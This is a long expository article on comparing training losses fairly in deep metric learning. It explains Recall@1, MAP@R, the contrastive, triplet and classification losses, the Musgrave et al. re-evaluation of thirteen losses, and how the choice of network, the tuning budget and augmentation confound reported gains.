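# Fair comparison of training losses in deep learning

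## What is being compared when two losses are compared

A training loss, also called an objective, is a formula that turns a neural network's output into a single number, which gets smaller as the output gets closer to the desired one. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce this number. Researchers propose new losses every year, usually supporting each with a table in which a network trained with it scores higher on a benchmark than networks trained with older losses.

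Each row in a table comparing losses reports the result of a whole training run. The loss differs from row to row, but the network, the image cropping, the effort spent on choosing settings, and the rule for picking which trained model to report may differ too. The table is fair evidence about the losses only if they account for the difference in score, and often they account for little of it. Metric learning, for example, trains networks to judge how similar two images are. When *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-ran metric learning losses from 2006 to 2019 under one protocol, the newer ones scored only marginally higher than the older ones.

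### Why the loss is not the score

Classification offers the simplest case. A classifier outputs one raw number z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y:

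L = −ln p(y)

Suppose there are three classes and the raw outputs are 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

Papers usually report a classifier's accuracy, the share of images for which the true class has the highest predicted probability. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot maximise accuracy directly because it needs to know which tiny changes to the parameters would improve the result. A tiny change almost never alters which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays flat and then jumps. Training uses cross-entropy as a substitute because it changes smoothly.

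One model can have a lower average cross-entropy loss than another and still be less accurate. For example, two models might classify the same two images, with two possible classes. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.51 on both images, so its average loss is 0.67 and its accuracy is 100%. Model B gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.45 on the other, so its average loss is 0.40 and its accuracy is 50%.

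There is a second gap, between the training data and the data that matter. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats a low training loss as useful only to the extent that it leads to good predictions on new examples.

The same mismatch occurs in other fields, such as survival prediction, which estimates how long patients will live. The score there depends only on whether the model ranks patients in the right order, while the standard losses depend on the predicted probabilities. *Value-Monotonicity Matters* (2026) measures the mismatch by how closely loss and score move together during training and by how much score a researcher gives up by picking the model with the lowest loss.

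### Embeddings and Recall@1

In metric learning, the network's output is an embedding, a vector of, say, 128 numbers for each image. Most methods scale the vector to length one, so the distance between two embeddings runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (opposite). Images of the same class should end up close together. The approach suits image search and face verification, where the system has to handle classes that were not in its training data. Benchmarks therefore use different classes for training and testing. *Maintaining Difficulty* (Tomchak, Marques and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice for CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, of training on 100 species and testing on the other 100.

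The main score is Recall@1. Each test image serves once as the query. The evaluator finds its nearest neighbour among the other test images and gives one point if the two share a class, otherwise none. Recall@1 is the average:

Recall@1 = (number of queries whose nearest neighbour has the same class) / (number of queries)

If the nearest neighbour of eight out of ten test images is of the same class as the image, Recall@1 is 80%. Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) point out in *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* that the name is misleading, because ordinary recall is the number of relevant items found divided by the total number of relevant items. If a query has nine other images of its class in the test set and one of them ranks first, ordinary recall at rank one is 1/9, while metric-learning Recall@1 is 1. Some papers therefore call the score Precision@1. The score is also coarse.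 In an example from Musgrave and colleagues, ten images are retrieved, and Recall@1 is 100% whether only the first is correct or all ten are.

Like accuracy, Recall@1 changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. Patel and colleagues replace each jump with a steep but smooth curve and train on the result. Most metric-learning losses do not use the ranking and are computed from distances between a few images at a time.

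### The contrastive and triplet losses

The contrastive loss of Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, takes pairs. With D for the distance between the two embeddings and m for a margin that the researcher sets:

similar pair: L = ½ D²

dissimilar pair: L = ½ max(0, m − D)²

With m = 1, a similar pair at distance 0.6 has a loss of 0.18, and a dissimilar pair at the same distance has a loss of 0.08. At distance 1.2, a dissimilar pair has a loss of zero, so training doesn't push it farther apart. Without dissimilar pairs, the network could reach a loss of zero by mapping every image to the same point.

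Musgrave and colleagues write the contrastive loss without the squares and with a separate threshold for each kind of pair. If the threshold is 0 for similar pairs and 1 for dissimilar pairs, a similar pair and a dissimilar pair that are both at distance 0.6 have losses of 0.6 and 0.4. The similar pair's loss is 1.5 times the dissimilar pair's, compared with more than twice in the squared version. Two papers that report results for "the contrastive loss" may therefore have minimised different functions.

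The triplet loss takes three images: an anchor a, a positive p of the same class and a negative n of another class. It compares two distances:

L = max(0, d(a,p) − d(a,n) + m)

If the positive is at distance 0.5 from the anchor, the negative is at 0.6, and the margin is 0.2, the triplet loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), a paper on face recognition, uses the same margin but squares the distances, which gives 0.25 − 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.09.

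If these three images were the whole test set, Recall@1 would be 1, because the anchor's nearest neighbour is the positive. Moving the negative to a distance of 0.9 would reduce the loss to zero and leave Recall@1 unchanged. If the negative stayed at 0.6 and the positive moved from 0.5 to 0.61, the loss would rise from 0.10 to 0.21, and Recall@1 would fall from 1 to 0 because the positive would now be farther from the anchor than the negative.

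An embedding can keep changing even when its triplet loss is near zero. Tomchak and colleagues trained on face photographs with a margin of 0.3. By the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), 80% of triplets had zero loss, and by the 22nd, 95% did. Yet the median difference between the negative and the positive distance kept growing, to about 1.1 at epoch 100, because the few triplets that still produced a loss kept changing the embedding for all the others.

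### What else goes into the score

The recipe is everything in training except the loss: the network, its starting weights, augmentation (random cropping and flipping of training images), regularisation (measures against memorising the training data), the optimiser, the batch size and the length of training. Tomchak and colleagues, for instance, started from EfficientNetB0 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and trained it with the Adam optimiser for 100 epochs on batches of 64 images. The main network to which researchers apply a loss, here EfficientNetB0, is called the backbone.

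A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) or the margin inside a loss. A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters. In cross-validation, which trains several times on different parts of the data, all the runs for one choice of hyperparameters count as one trial. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the computing time, used to search for good hyperparameters for one method. The search space is the set of hyperparameters that vary and the range of values each can take.

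A run's seed is the number that determines its random choices, such as the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during training.

The network learns from the training set. The researcher compares hyperparameters and checkpoints on the validation set, and should use the test set once, for the final score. Many metric-learning benchmarks have only a training set and a test set, so the validation set has to come out of the training set. To choose a learning rate and a training length, Patel and colleagues train on half of the training classes and validate on the other half. They then train once more on all the training classes and measure the test score.

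With these terms the reported score becomes a function of five things:

S = S(ℓ, r, λ, σ, s)

Here ℓ is the loss, r the recipe, λ the hyperparameters, σ the selection rule and s the seed. In practice, the selection rule determines λ. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) describes a procedure in which the researcher draws T candidate settings at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. If the researcher selects by test accuracy instead, σ is a different rule and S will usually be higher.

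A paper's reported gain is the difference between two values of S. The effect of the loss is the part of that difference that remains when r, σ and the budget for finding λ are the same for both losses, averaged over seeds. The invented numbers below show how much the reported gain can differ from this effect. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Invented example | Recall@1 (%) | Change |
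|---|---|---|
| Old loss, old network, default hyperparameters, last checkpoint, average seed | 60.0 | |
| Newer network and more varied cropping | 63.0 | +3.0 |
| Learning rate tuned over many trials | 64.2 | +1.2 |
| Checkpoint with the best test score | 64.7 | +0.5 |
| Best of several seeds in place of the average | 65.0 | +0.3 |
| New loss in place of the old | 66.0 | +1.0 |

The paper reports 60.0 for the old loss and 66.0 for the new one, both from real runs. The old loss could also have gained 5 of those 6 points from the other changes. The remaining point is due to the new loss in this recipe. On the old network, the new loss might gain 2 points or none, because the effects of the factors need not be additive.

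The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) reprints a table from the 2017 paper that introduced the margin loss. The margin loss scores 72.7 and the best older method 69.5. The textbook adds a column for the network, which is ResNet50 for the margin loss and the older GoogleNet or Inception-BN for every other method. Because the network changed along with the loss, the table doesn't show how much of the 3.2-point gain came from the loss.

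Whether a 1-point effect is visible depends on the benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 times per network, with new data splits, new hyperparameter draws and new seeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.3 points. On MNIST-1D, a small artificial test bed, it was between 1.8 and 2.5 points, so a single pair of runs could easily hide a 1-point gain or show one where none exists.

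### Three meanings of "fair"

Researchers who call a comparison fair may mean that every method ran with the same settings. Such a comparison shows only how the score changes when someone swaps the loss in that training set-up and changes nothing else. But one shared setting can suit some losses and put others at a disadvantage. When Musgrave and colleagues trained every loss with batches of 32 images, FastAP, a loss that approximates a ranking score within each batch, trailed most others on the bird photographs. With batches of 256, it caught up. The loss of Patel and colleagues needs a good estimate of the ranking, and they train it on batches of 4,000 images for most datasets. Testing that loss at batch size 32 would treat it the same as the others, but in a set-up that its users have no reason to choose.

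"Fair" can also mean that each method ran with the settings its own authors chose, or that its score comes straight from their paper. Such a comparison shows which published system performs best as a whole. That is useful to an engineer who plans to run one unchanged, but it cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the rest of the recipe. The published settings may also have been chosen for a different goal. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compares two runs of the same optimiser on the same network, tuned by the same search over the same 100 hyperparameter settings but with different limits on the number of training steps. The run with the higher limit looks slower because its learning rate decays over a longer schedule, although both reach roughly the same validation error. A reader who saw only that run's curve in a paper could wrongly conclude that the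 method is slow.

The remaining kind of comparison gives each method the same tuning budget and measures how good each loss can get within it. This is closest to what a claim of a better loss implies. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) ran a grid search for every method, while Musgrave and colleagues gave each loss 50 rounds of an automated search. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend random search with the same number of draws for all methods.

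Giving two losses the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. With three candidate values per hyperparameter, a full grid takes 3 trials for a loss with only a margin to tune and 81 for a loss with four hyperparameters, so a budget of 50 trials covers the first grid but not the second. The ranking of the losses can also change with the size of the budget. Trials can also differ in how much compute they use. *TrivialAugment* (2021), a paper on automatic image augmentation, compares methods within the same training pipeline and separately compares accuracy against the total compute used for search and training.

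The same loss can win under one meaning of the comparison and tie under another, even if both experiments are done correctly. For example, a loss that works at almost any learning rate will tend to lead when every method runs at shared default settings, and to lose that lead once its rivals get 50 tuning trials each. The lead at default settings still matters to a team that can do only one run.

Most careful re-evaluations combine shared settings with equal tuning. In a matched comparison, the methods share the recipe, the tuning budget and the selection rule, and differ only in the loss. The search includes each loss's own hyperparameters, such as the margin. If a loss is known to depend on some part of the recipe, as FastAP does on batch size, every method's search has to include that part, or the comparison has to be run at more than one value of it.

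## Thirteen metric-learning losses re-run under one protocol

Anyone who followed metric learning through its results tables between 2016 and 2019 saw accuracy climb every year. Before training anything, Musgrave and colleagues worked out how large the claimed progress was. They took the tables of papers that had introduced recent methods. Eleven of these included the contrastive loss and twelve the triplet loss, and for each paper they computed

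relative gain = (score of the new method − score of the old loss) / (score of the old loss)

Reported gains over the contrastive loss often exceeded 100%, and gains over the triplet loss came close to 50%. The percentages are this large because the old losses' scores were very low. On a companion web page, Musgrave and colleagues list ten papers that gave a contrastive-loss score on CUB-200-2011 (CUB200), a dataset of bird photographs. Five of them gave the same Precision@1, 26.4%. Against that baseline, a new loss that reaches 55% has a relative gain of 108%. Most papers had copied the old figures instead of training the old losses themselves. None of the papers discussed on the companion page used a validation set or gave confidence intervals.

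### The losses

Musgrave and colleagues trained 13 losses published between 2006 and 2019. A fourteenth entry combines one of them, the multi-similarity loss, with the mining rule proposed with it, which picks the most informative pairs in a batch.

The losses belong to two families. Embedding losses, such as the contrastive and triplet losses, compare the images in a batch with one another. Classification losses give every training class a learnable vector, often called a proxy, and compare each image with these vectors. After training, the researcher discards the vectors and keeps the embedding. The normalized softmax loss, for example, is cross-entropy computed on the cosines between an image's embedding and the class vectors. CosFace, a loss from face recognition, adds a margin m:

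L = −ln [ exp(s(cos θ(y) − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ(y) − m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θ(k)) ) ]

Here θ(k) is the angle between the embedding and the vector of class k, y is the true class, s is a scale, and the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes, s = 10, and cosines of 0.6 with the true class and 0.4 with the other, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with m = 0.3. Training therefore keeps pulling the image towards its own class long after the classifier would get it right. ArcFace, also from face recognition, adds the margin to the angle instead of the cosine. Metric-learning papers had left both losses out of their comparisons, although nothing in the formulas is specific to faces.

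### One recipe and one search

The comparison used the same network for every loss, a BN-Inception pretrained on ImageNet with a 128-dimensional output. Each batch held 32 images. Embedding losses need pairs from the same class, so their batches had four images from each of eight classes, while batches for classification losses had one image from each of 32 classes. Each training image was resized so that its shorter side measured 256 pixels, then randomly cropped to a size between 40 and 256 pixels with an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. The crop was resized to 227 by 227 pixels and flipped half the time. The optimiser was RMSprop with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

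Bayesian optimisation tuned each loss's own settings separately for each dataset. It ran for 50 rounds, using the results of earlier rounds to choose which values to try next. Each round tested one set of values with 4-fold cross-validation, and each fold consisted of whole classes.

On CUB200, the protocol uses species 1 to 100 for training and validation and species 101 to 200 for testing, as in earlier papers. It splits the first hundred species into four blocks of 25, trains a model on three blocks and measures its accuracy on the fourth, repeating this until each block has been used once for validation. The validation species are therefore new to the model, as the test species are. Validating on new photographs of the 75 training species would favour settings that help the network recognise those species.

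Training stops when validation accuracy levels off. For the best settings, Musgrave and colleagues load the best checkpoint of each of the four models and score the test classes in two ways. The "separated" score averages the four models' scores, each computed from that model's own 128-number embedding. For the "concatenated" score, they join each image's four embeddings into one 512-number vector, which uses the four models as an ensemble. They repeat the final training ten times and report the mean with a 95% confidence interval.

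For one loss on one dataset, the search takes 50 × 4 = 200 training runs and the final repetitions take 10 × 4 = 40 more, so each cell of the results table requires 240 runs. According to the companion page, the search alone trained 8,400 models across 14 entries and three datasets. The final runs bring the total to 10,080. The compute required also limits the search space, because searching a few more hyperparameters with the same care would have multiplied the number of runs.

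### MAP@R

The main score in the study is mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. R is the number of other images in the test set that belong to the query's class. The evaluator retrieves the R nearest neighbours of the query and computes

MAP@R = (1/R) × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(R)]

P(i) is the share of correct images among the first i neighbours if neighbour i is correct, and zero otherwise. The final score is the average over all queries.

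Suppose a query has R = 5 and a model retrieves correct neighbours at ranks 1, 3 and 4 only. Then P(1) = 1, P(3) = 2/3 and P(4) = 3/4, while P(2) and P(5) are zero. The sum is 2.42, so MAP@R is 0.48. A second model gets rank 1 wrong and ranks 2 to 5 right. Its MAP@R is higher, at (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 5 = 0.54, but its Recall@1 is 0 and the first model's is 1. A third model that gets only rank 1 right has a MAP@R of 0.20 and the same Recall@1 as the first.

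R-precision, a simpler score, is the share of correct images among the R nearest neighbours, but it ignores their order. Musgrave and colleagues give an example with R = 10. A list with correct images only at ranks 1 and 2 has the same R-precision, 20%, as a list with correct images only at ranks 1 and 10. MAP@R is 20% for the first list and 12% for the second.

MAP@R also fluctuates less than Recall@1 during training, which makes it easier to pick the best checkpoint. Musgrave and colleagues found that the correlation between validation accuracy at one check and the next was 0.81 for MAP@R and 0.73 for Recall@1. They rejected a third common score, normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how well clusters of the embeddings match the true classes. On Stanford Online Products (SOP), a set of photographs of more than 22,000 products, untrained networks with random weights had NMI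 scores between 73 and 81 out of 100.

MAP@R also has a limitation, because it scores each query separately and so doesn't measure whether one similarity threshold works for all queries. Suppose query A has similarity 0.9 to its one correct image and 0.7 to a wrong one, and query B has 0.6 and 0.4. Both queries have a perfect MAP@R, but no single threshold accepts both correct pairs and rejects both wrong ones, since B's correct pair is less similar than A's wrong pair. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) therefore computes one average precision over a ranking of all pairs, which gives 0.83 for this example. The same paper turns this score into a loss, gSAP, which at equal precision finds up to four times as many correct pairs as the strongest loss built on the per-query score. Such a gain would help a face-verification system, which applies one threshold to everybody,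 but neither Recall@1 nor MAP@R would show it.

### Results on birds, cars and products

The table gives the concatenated Precision@1 for every entry. Cars196 contains photographs of 196 car models. Most of the 95% intervals extend 0.2 to 0.6 points in each direction.

| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
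| NT-Xent | 2016 | 66.6 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Margin, one boundary per class | 2017 | 64.4 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Signal-to-noise contrastive | 2019 | 66.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
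| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| Multi-similarity with mining | 2019 | 67.7 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

The contrastive loss, from 2006, scores highest on CUB200, but its 0.4-point lead over multi-similarity with mining is within the noise, since their intervals overlap. It ranks ninth on Cars196, 3.7 points behind CosFace, and tenth on SOP, 3.1 points behind ArcFace. These two gaps are several times wider than the intervals, so the newer losses do better on those datasets. The relative gains are 4.6% and 4.2%, whereas papers in the field had often reported gains of more than 100%. The best newer loss beats the triplet loss by 5% to 8%, depending on the dataset.

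The results are similar when averaged by year. On CUB200, the two losses from 2006 and the six entries from 2019 both average 66.2. The 2019 entries average 2.7 points higher on Cars196 and 1.8 points higher on SOP.

The five classification losses take the top five places on SOP, probably because the dataset has so many classes. With a batch of 32, an embedding loss compares images from eight products at a time, while a classification loss compares every image with the vectors of more than 8,000 training products.

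Some of these rankings depend on the score used. On Cars196, CosFace leads multi-similarity by 0.4 points in Precision@1 but trails it by 0.5 points in MAP@R (27.6 against 28.1). On the same dataset with 128-dimensional embeddings, ArcFace beats the contrastive loss by 2.3 points in Precision@1, but the two are level in MAP@R, at 17.1 and 17.2. ArcFace finds a correct nearest neighbour more often but is no better at retrieving the rest of the class.

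### What the protocol left fixed

Each search covered only the loss's own settings, including the learning rate of a classification loss's class vectors. The network's learning rate stayed at one millionth throughout. Musgrave and colleagues defend this on the companion page, saying that they know of no theoretical reason why another network, optimiser or learning rate would favour one loss over the rest, and that a search including them all would be too large to run. The use of RMSprop gives the first argument some support, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a loss that simply produces larger gradients doesn't get larger steps. But losses also differ in how noisy their gradients are and how fast they converge, and the study includes no experiment with a second learning rate to show whether the ranking holds.

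The searches were also unequal in difficulty. The triplet loss has one setting to tune and SoftTriple has five, but both got 50 rounds. Part of the contrastive loss's search was also wasted because the range for its positive threshold included negative values, which all act the same as zero, and the winning threshold on CUB200 was one of these (−0.2).

The best hyperparameter values differed enough between datasets to justify a separate search for each. The best triplet margin was 0.119 on Cars196 and 0.045 on SOP. The best temperature for NT-Xent, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the hardest pairs, was 0.0219 on Cars196 and 0.0002 on SOP, about a hundredfold difference. A single default temperature for all three datasets would have put NT-Xent at a disadvantage on at least one.

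Batch size is the fixed setting whose effect was tested directly. Musgrave and colleagues chose 32 to save computing time and because people who train on large images often cannot fit larger batches into memory. They accept that larger batches should in theory favour embedding losses, which get many more pairs to compare, so they repeated the whole search on CUB200 with batches of 256. FastAP rose from 63.2 to 66.5 in concatenated Precision@1 and from 23.5 to 26.2 in MAP@R.

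Musgrave and colleagues describe the other results as roughly unchanged, which slightly understates the differences. Multi-similarity gained almost as much as FastAP, rising from 65.0 to 68.0. ArcFace lost 0.9 points and CosFace 0.6. The contrastive loss fell from 68.1 to 67.6 and from first place to third, behind the two multi-similarity entries. The main finding, that the losses perform similarly, holds at both batch sizes, with about 4.6 points between the best and the worst instead of 5.0, but their ranking changes. There is no equivalent test for Cars196 or SOP.

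The confidence intervals cover only the variation between random seeds, because they come from ten repetitions of the final training with the hyperparameters already chosen. Each loss had only one hyperparameter search per dataset and batch size. If a second search had found better settings, the new score could easily lie outside the old interval.

Finally, no model in the study trained on all the available data. Each of the four CUB200 models trained on 75 of the 100 species, and the study joined their small embeddings into one of 512 dimensions. An engineer would more often train one model with a large embedding on all the data, and a loss that does well in the study's set-up may not do well there.

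### How later papers used the protocol

DeMoor and Prevost (2024), in *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning*, tested that last possibility. Their warped softmax loss compares embeddings with class vectors by Euclidean distance and makes embeddings settle at a chosen distance beyond their own class vector, on the side away from the other classes. In an appendix, they re-ran the protocol with 50 rounds of search, four folds and ten final runs. On each dataset, they compared their loss with three of the strongest losses from the 2020 study and two or three newer ones. All losses shared one recipe, with ResNet50 for birds and cars and BN-Inception for products.

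They then added a category called "Complete", in which a single model with a 512-dimensional embedding trains on all the training classes, using the settings the search had already found. Since no classes are left for validation, the number of epochs comes from the average length of the earlier runs.

Their main results table compares against published scores, as is more usual, but they re-ran the closest older loss, ProxyNCA++, themselves. The next table gives the warped softmax's lead over ProxyNCA++ in Precision@1 points, calculated from their figures.

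| Comparison | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table, tuned on a validation set | +5.9 | +6.6 | +2.9 |
| Re-run protocol, four models joined | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Re-run protocol, "Complete" | +1.6 | +5.4 | −0.1 |

The lead shrinks in every column once both losses get the same search, and it disappears on SOP. Part of the change on SOP may come from the switch of network, since the main table uses ResNet50 there. With four models joined, ProxyNCA (2017) scores best on SOP and CosFace (2018) scores best on Cars196. The warped softmax scores best on CUB200, with 69.6 against 67.2 for the runner-up. The contrastive loss, which led in 2020, is now sixth of seven, though only one point behind the runner-up.

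Some losses scored much lower in the "Complete" runs. Multi-similarity fell from 89.6 to 61.4 on Cars196. Proxy-Anchor, a 2020 loss that also uses class vectors, fell from 74.7 to 58.8 on SOP, with an interval of ±16 points. Both had been competitive in the cross-validated runs. The settings were tuned for small embeddings and three quarters of the classes, and they did not transfer for these two losses. A protocol that chooses settings in one set-up and reports scores in another would need a second search.

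Some papers used the protocol alongside the older style of evaluation. *Learning with Memory-based Virtual Classes for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) copied the protocol almost exactly, including the crop sizes and learning rate. *Deep Relational Metric Learning* (2021) kept the conventional evaluation for its main results and added results under the new protocol in an appendix, acknowledging that readers could question conclusions drawn without a validation set. Its method also improved the triplet loss, Proxy-Anchor and CosFace under the new protocol. The appendix describes training on one block of classes and validating on the other three, which is the reverse of the original protocol and may be a writing error.

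In *Mean Field Theory in Deep Metric Learning* (2023), the two new losses lead on CUB200 in MAP@R and R-precision, but Proxy-Anchor has the better Precision@1 with 128-dimensional embeddings, so Precision@1 alone would show no gain in that setting. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) presents the conventional comparison first, in which its loss has a Recall@1 of 73.4 on CUB200 against 71.4 for the best rival. Its loss also leads in the re-run under the 2020 protocol, which is in the supplement.

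Other papers adopted parts of the design. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023), which changes how the network summarises an image, not the loss, kept the four folds, the batch size and MAP@R but trained each fold's model three times instead of ten. It reports the average score over all 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways of choosing one model per fold. These 81 scores come from only 12 trained models, so they provide much less evidence than 81 independent scores would. *Combined Hyperbolic and Euclidean Soft Triple Loss Beyond the Single Space* (2025) adopted MAP@R alongside Recall@k but kept the conventional data split.

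DeMoor and Prevost wrote in 2024 that most metric-learning papers still tuned hyperparameters directly on the test set. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Collapse Loss for Deep Metric Learning Based on Coding Rate Metric*, describe training and test halves but no validation classes. They vary the weight of one term of their loss, find that Recall@1 on CUB200 peaks at 71.7, and compare that peak with the best rival's 70.6. They also report NMI of around 90 on SOP, where untrained networks already score between 73 and 81. *CouCE* (2026) also uses the old split into halves and gives one fixed value for each of its three loss weights.

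Patel and colleagues could not use the protocol as it stands because their loss needs batches of thousands of images and the protocol does not accommodate mixup, a technique that blends training examples. Using their own split of the training classes, they searched over the learning rate, its decay and the number of epochs, and left the settings inside their loss fixed. The 2020 study did almost the reverse. Neither search covers both groups of settings, so a loss that needs both an unusual learning rate and an unusual margin could lose under either. Apart from their own work, Patel and colleagues knew of only one method in their comparison, ProxyNCA++, that had been tuned on proper validation data.

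Pretrained networks have also grown much stronger since 2020, and some comparisons no longer train them further. *Variance & Greediness* (2026) freezes a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and trains only two small layers on top of it, with the same optimiser, batch size of 512 and 100 epochs for every loss. This takes less compute, but it measures how well each loss trains those small layers, and the results may differ when the whole network is trained. The paper gives a margin of 1.0 for the triplet loss and then calls 2.0 a stable default. Musgrave and colleagues had found the best value to be between 0.05 and 0.14, though for a different network.

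*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (October 2026) also changes only the loss and keeps the rest of an established training recipe. One experiment takes a pretrained CLIP model, which matches images with captions, and trains it for five more epochs on the same data with each of three losses. Alongside the usual per-query scores, the paper reports average precision over one list of all pairs, which measures whether a loss makes similarities comparable across queries. The 2020 study's scores do not measure this.

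## Network, augmentation and regularisation

Musgrave and colleagues compared losses under a fixed training recipe. Changing the recipe while keeping the loss fixed shows how much the recipe alone can improve results. In metric learning, this gain can exceed the 5 points that separated the best loss from the worst on CUB200 in their study.

### What a network scores before training

Metric-learning networks usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they can already match images of birds or cars to some extent before training with a metric-learning loss. Musgrave and colleagues measured this ability in three common networks. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the outputs vary most, to reduce each network's output to 512 numbers. They then scaled the result to length one and computed Recall@1.

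| Test set | GoogleNet | BN-Inception | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 41.1 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Cars196 | 33.9 | 46.9 | 43.5 |
| SOP | 45.2 | 50.7 | 52.9 |

BN-Inception is essentially GoogleNet with batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using the mean and variance of each batch. It starts 10 points ahead of GoogleNet on CUB200 and 13 points ahead on Cars196.

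Even this starting score depends on how the network's output is compressed. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, compressed the output with a randomly initialised layer instead. On CUB200 they got 45.4 for GoogleNet, 48.8 for BN-Inception and 43.8 for ResNet50, which puts GoogleNet ahead of ResNet50. The usual output size is 512 numbers for GoogleNet and BN-Inception but 128 for ResNet50, and randomly compressing to 128 numbers probably loses more information.

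Much of a better network's initial advantage remains after training. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* lists the published CUB200 scores of three losses trained on GoogleNet with 64 outputs: 42.6 for the triplet loss, 43.6 for the lifted structure loss and 45.4 for the N-pairs loss. Re-run on BN-Inception, also with 64 outputs, they scored 50.9, 51.7 and 53.7. Each gained about 8 points with the same formula, although a new grid search and a new batch size may account for some of that.

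Using a newer network can add many points to a loss's reported gain, as it did for the margin loss of 2017. With a ResNet50 and 128 outputs, the margin loss had a published CUB200 score of 63.6, 18 points above that of N-pairs, which used an older network. The 2019 re-run trained both losses on the same networks with 64 outputs. The margin loss scored 51.3 on BN-Inception, 2.4 points below N-pairs, and 59.6 on ResNet50, 3.5 points above. These figures may understate the margin loss, because the re-run used batches of 120 images and the loss does worse with batches above 32, but its lead is still much smaller than the published 18 points.

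In the same experiment, moving to a better network, ResNet50, did not help every loss equally. Of the ten losses scored on both networks, seven gained between 2.4 and 8.3 points and three, including the triplet loss, lost between 1.2 and 2.7. According to the paper's text, only the margin loss clearly benefited, but in its table the prototypical loss gained 6.6 points and the angular loss 5.9. The margin loss rose from seventh place to second, so two research groups running careful comparisons on different networks could disagree about whether it is a good loss.

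### Output size, frozen layers and cropping

The number of outputs, or embedding size, varied as much as the network. Published scores on CUB200 came from embeddings of size 64, 128 or 512, and one ensemble joined twelve embeddings of size 48. Many papers justified their choice with a 2016 finding that size makes no difference. In the 2019 re-run, the ranked list loss scored 51.4 with 64 outputs and without some extra layers, down from the published 57.4 with 512 outputs. The angular loss did worse at 64 outputs on Cars196 and SOP, although the paper that introduced it had reported no effect of size.

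Equal embedding size is not always easy to define. The best loss in the re-run, a softmax over class vectors, used 2,048 outputs, each rounded to a single bit, while most of the other embeddings had 64 numbers of 32 bits. Both take 2,048 bits of storage per image, so the comparison is fair if storage is the constraint, but the softmax had 32 times as many dimensions in which to separate the classes.

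Smaller choices often go unreported. Musgrave and colleagues found that the released code of a 2019 paper kept the batch normalisation parameters frozen at their pretrained values during training. A comment in the code put the benefit at 2 points on CUB200, but the paper didn't mention the freezing. Most papers also describe resizing each image to 256 by 256 pixels and cutting out a random square of 227 by 227, but the code of several varies the crop's size and shape too, which gives the network more varied images and makes them harder to memorise. A baseline re-implemented from the text would score lower than it would in the original code, and readers of a table with one row per method would attribute the difference to the new loss.

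### One factor at a time

Roth and colleagues measured the influence of each of these choices. Their standard recipe was a ResNet50 with frozen batch normalisation and 128 outputs, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Each run lasted 150 epochs on birds and cars and 100 on products. For each of five losses, they changed one part of the recipe at a time and recorded six scores, including Recall@1. They divided each score by the best value that loss had reached over the settings tried, so the results are relative changes.

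Larger batches generally helped, most on SOP. Weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step to discourage memorising, changed the scores by up to 5%, which would be about 3 points for a loss with a Recall@1 of 62. The best amount differed between losses and datasets, and Roth and colleagues note that many papers do not report the value they used.

Every loss performed better on every dataset with images of 256 by 256 pixels than with images of 224 by 224. Random changes of colour and brightness helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Crops of varying size and shape generally worked better than plain resizing and cropping, which supports the suspicion about the unreported crops.

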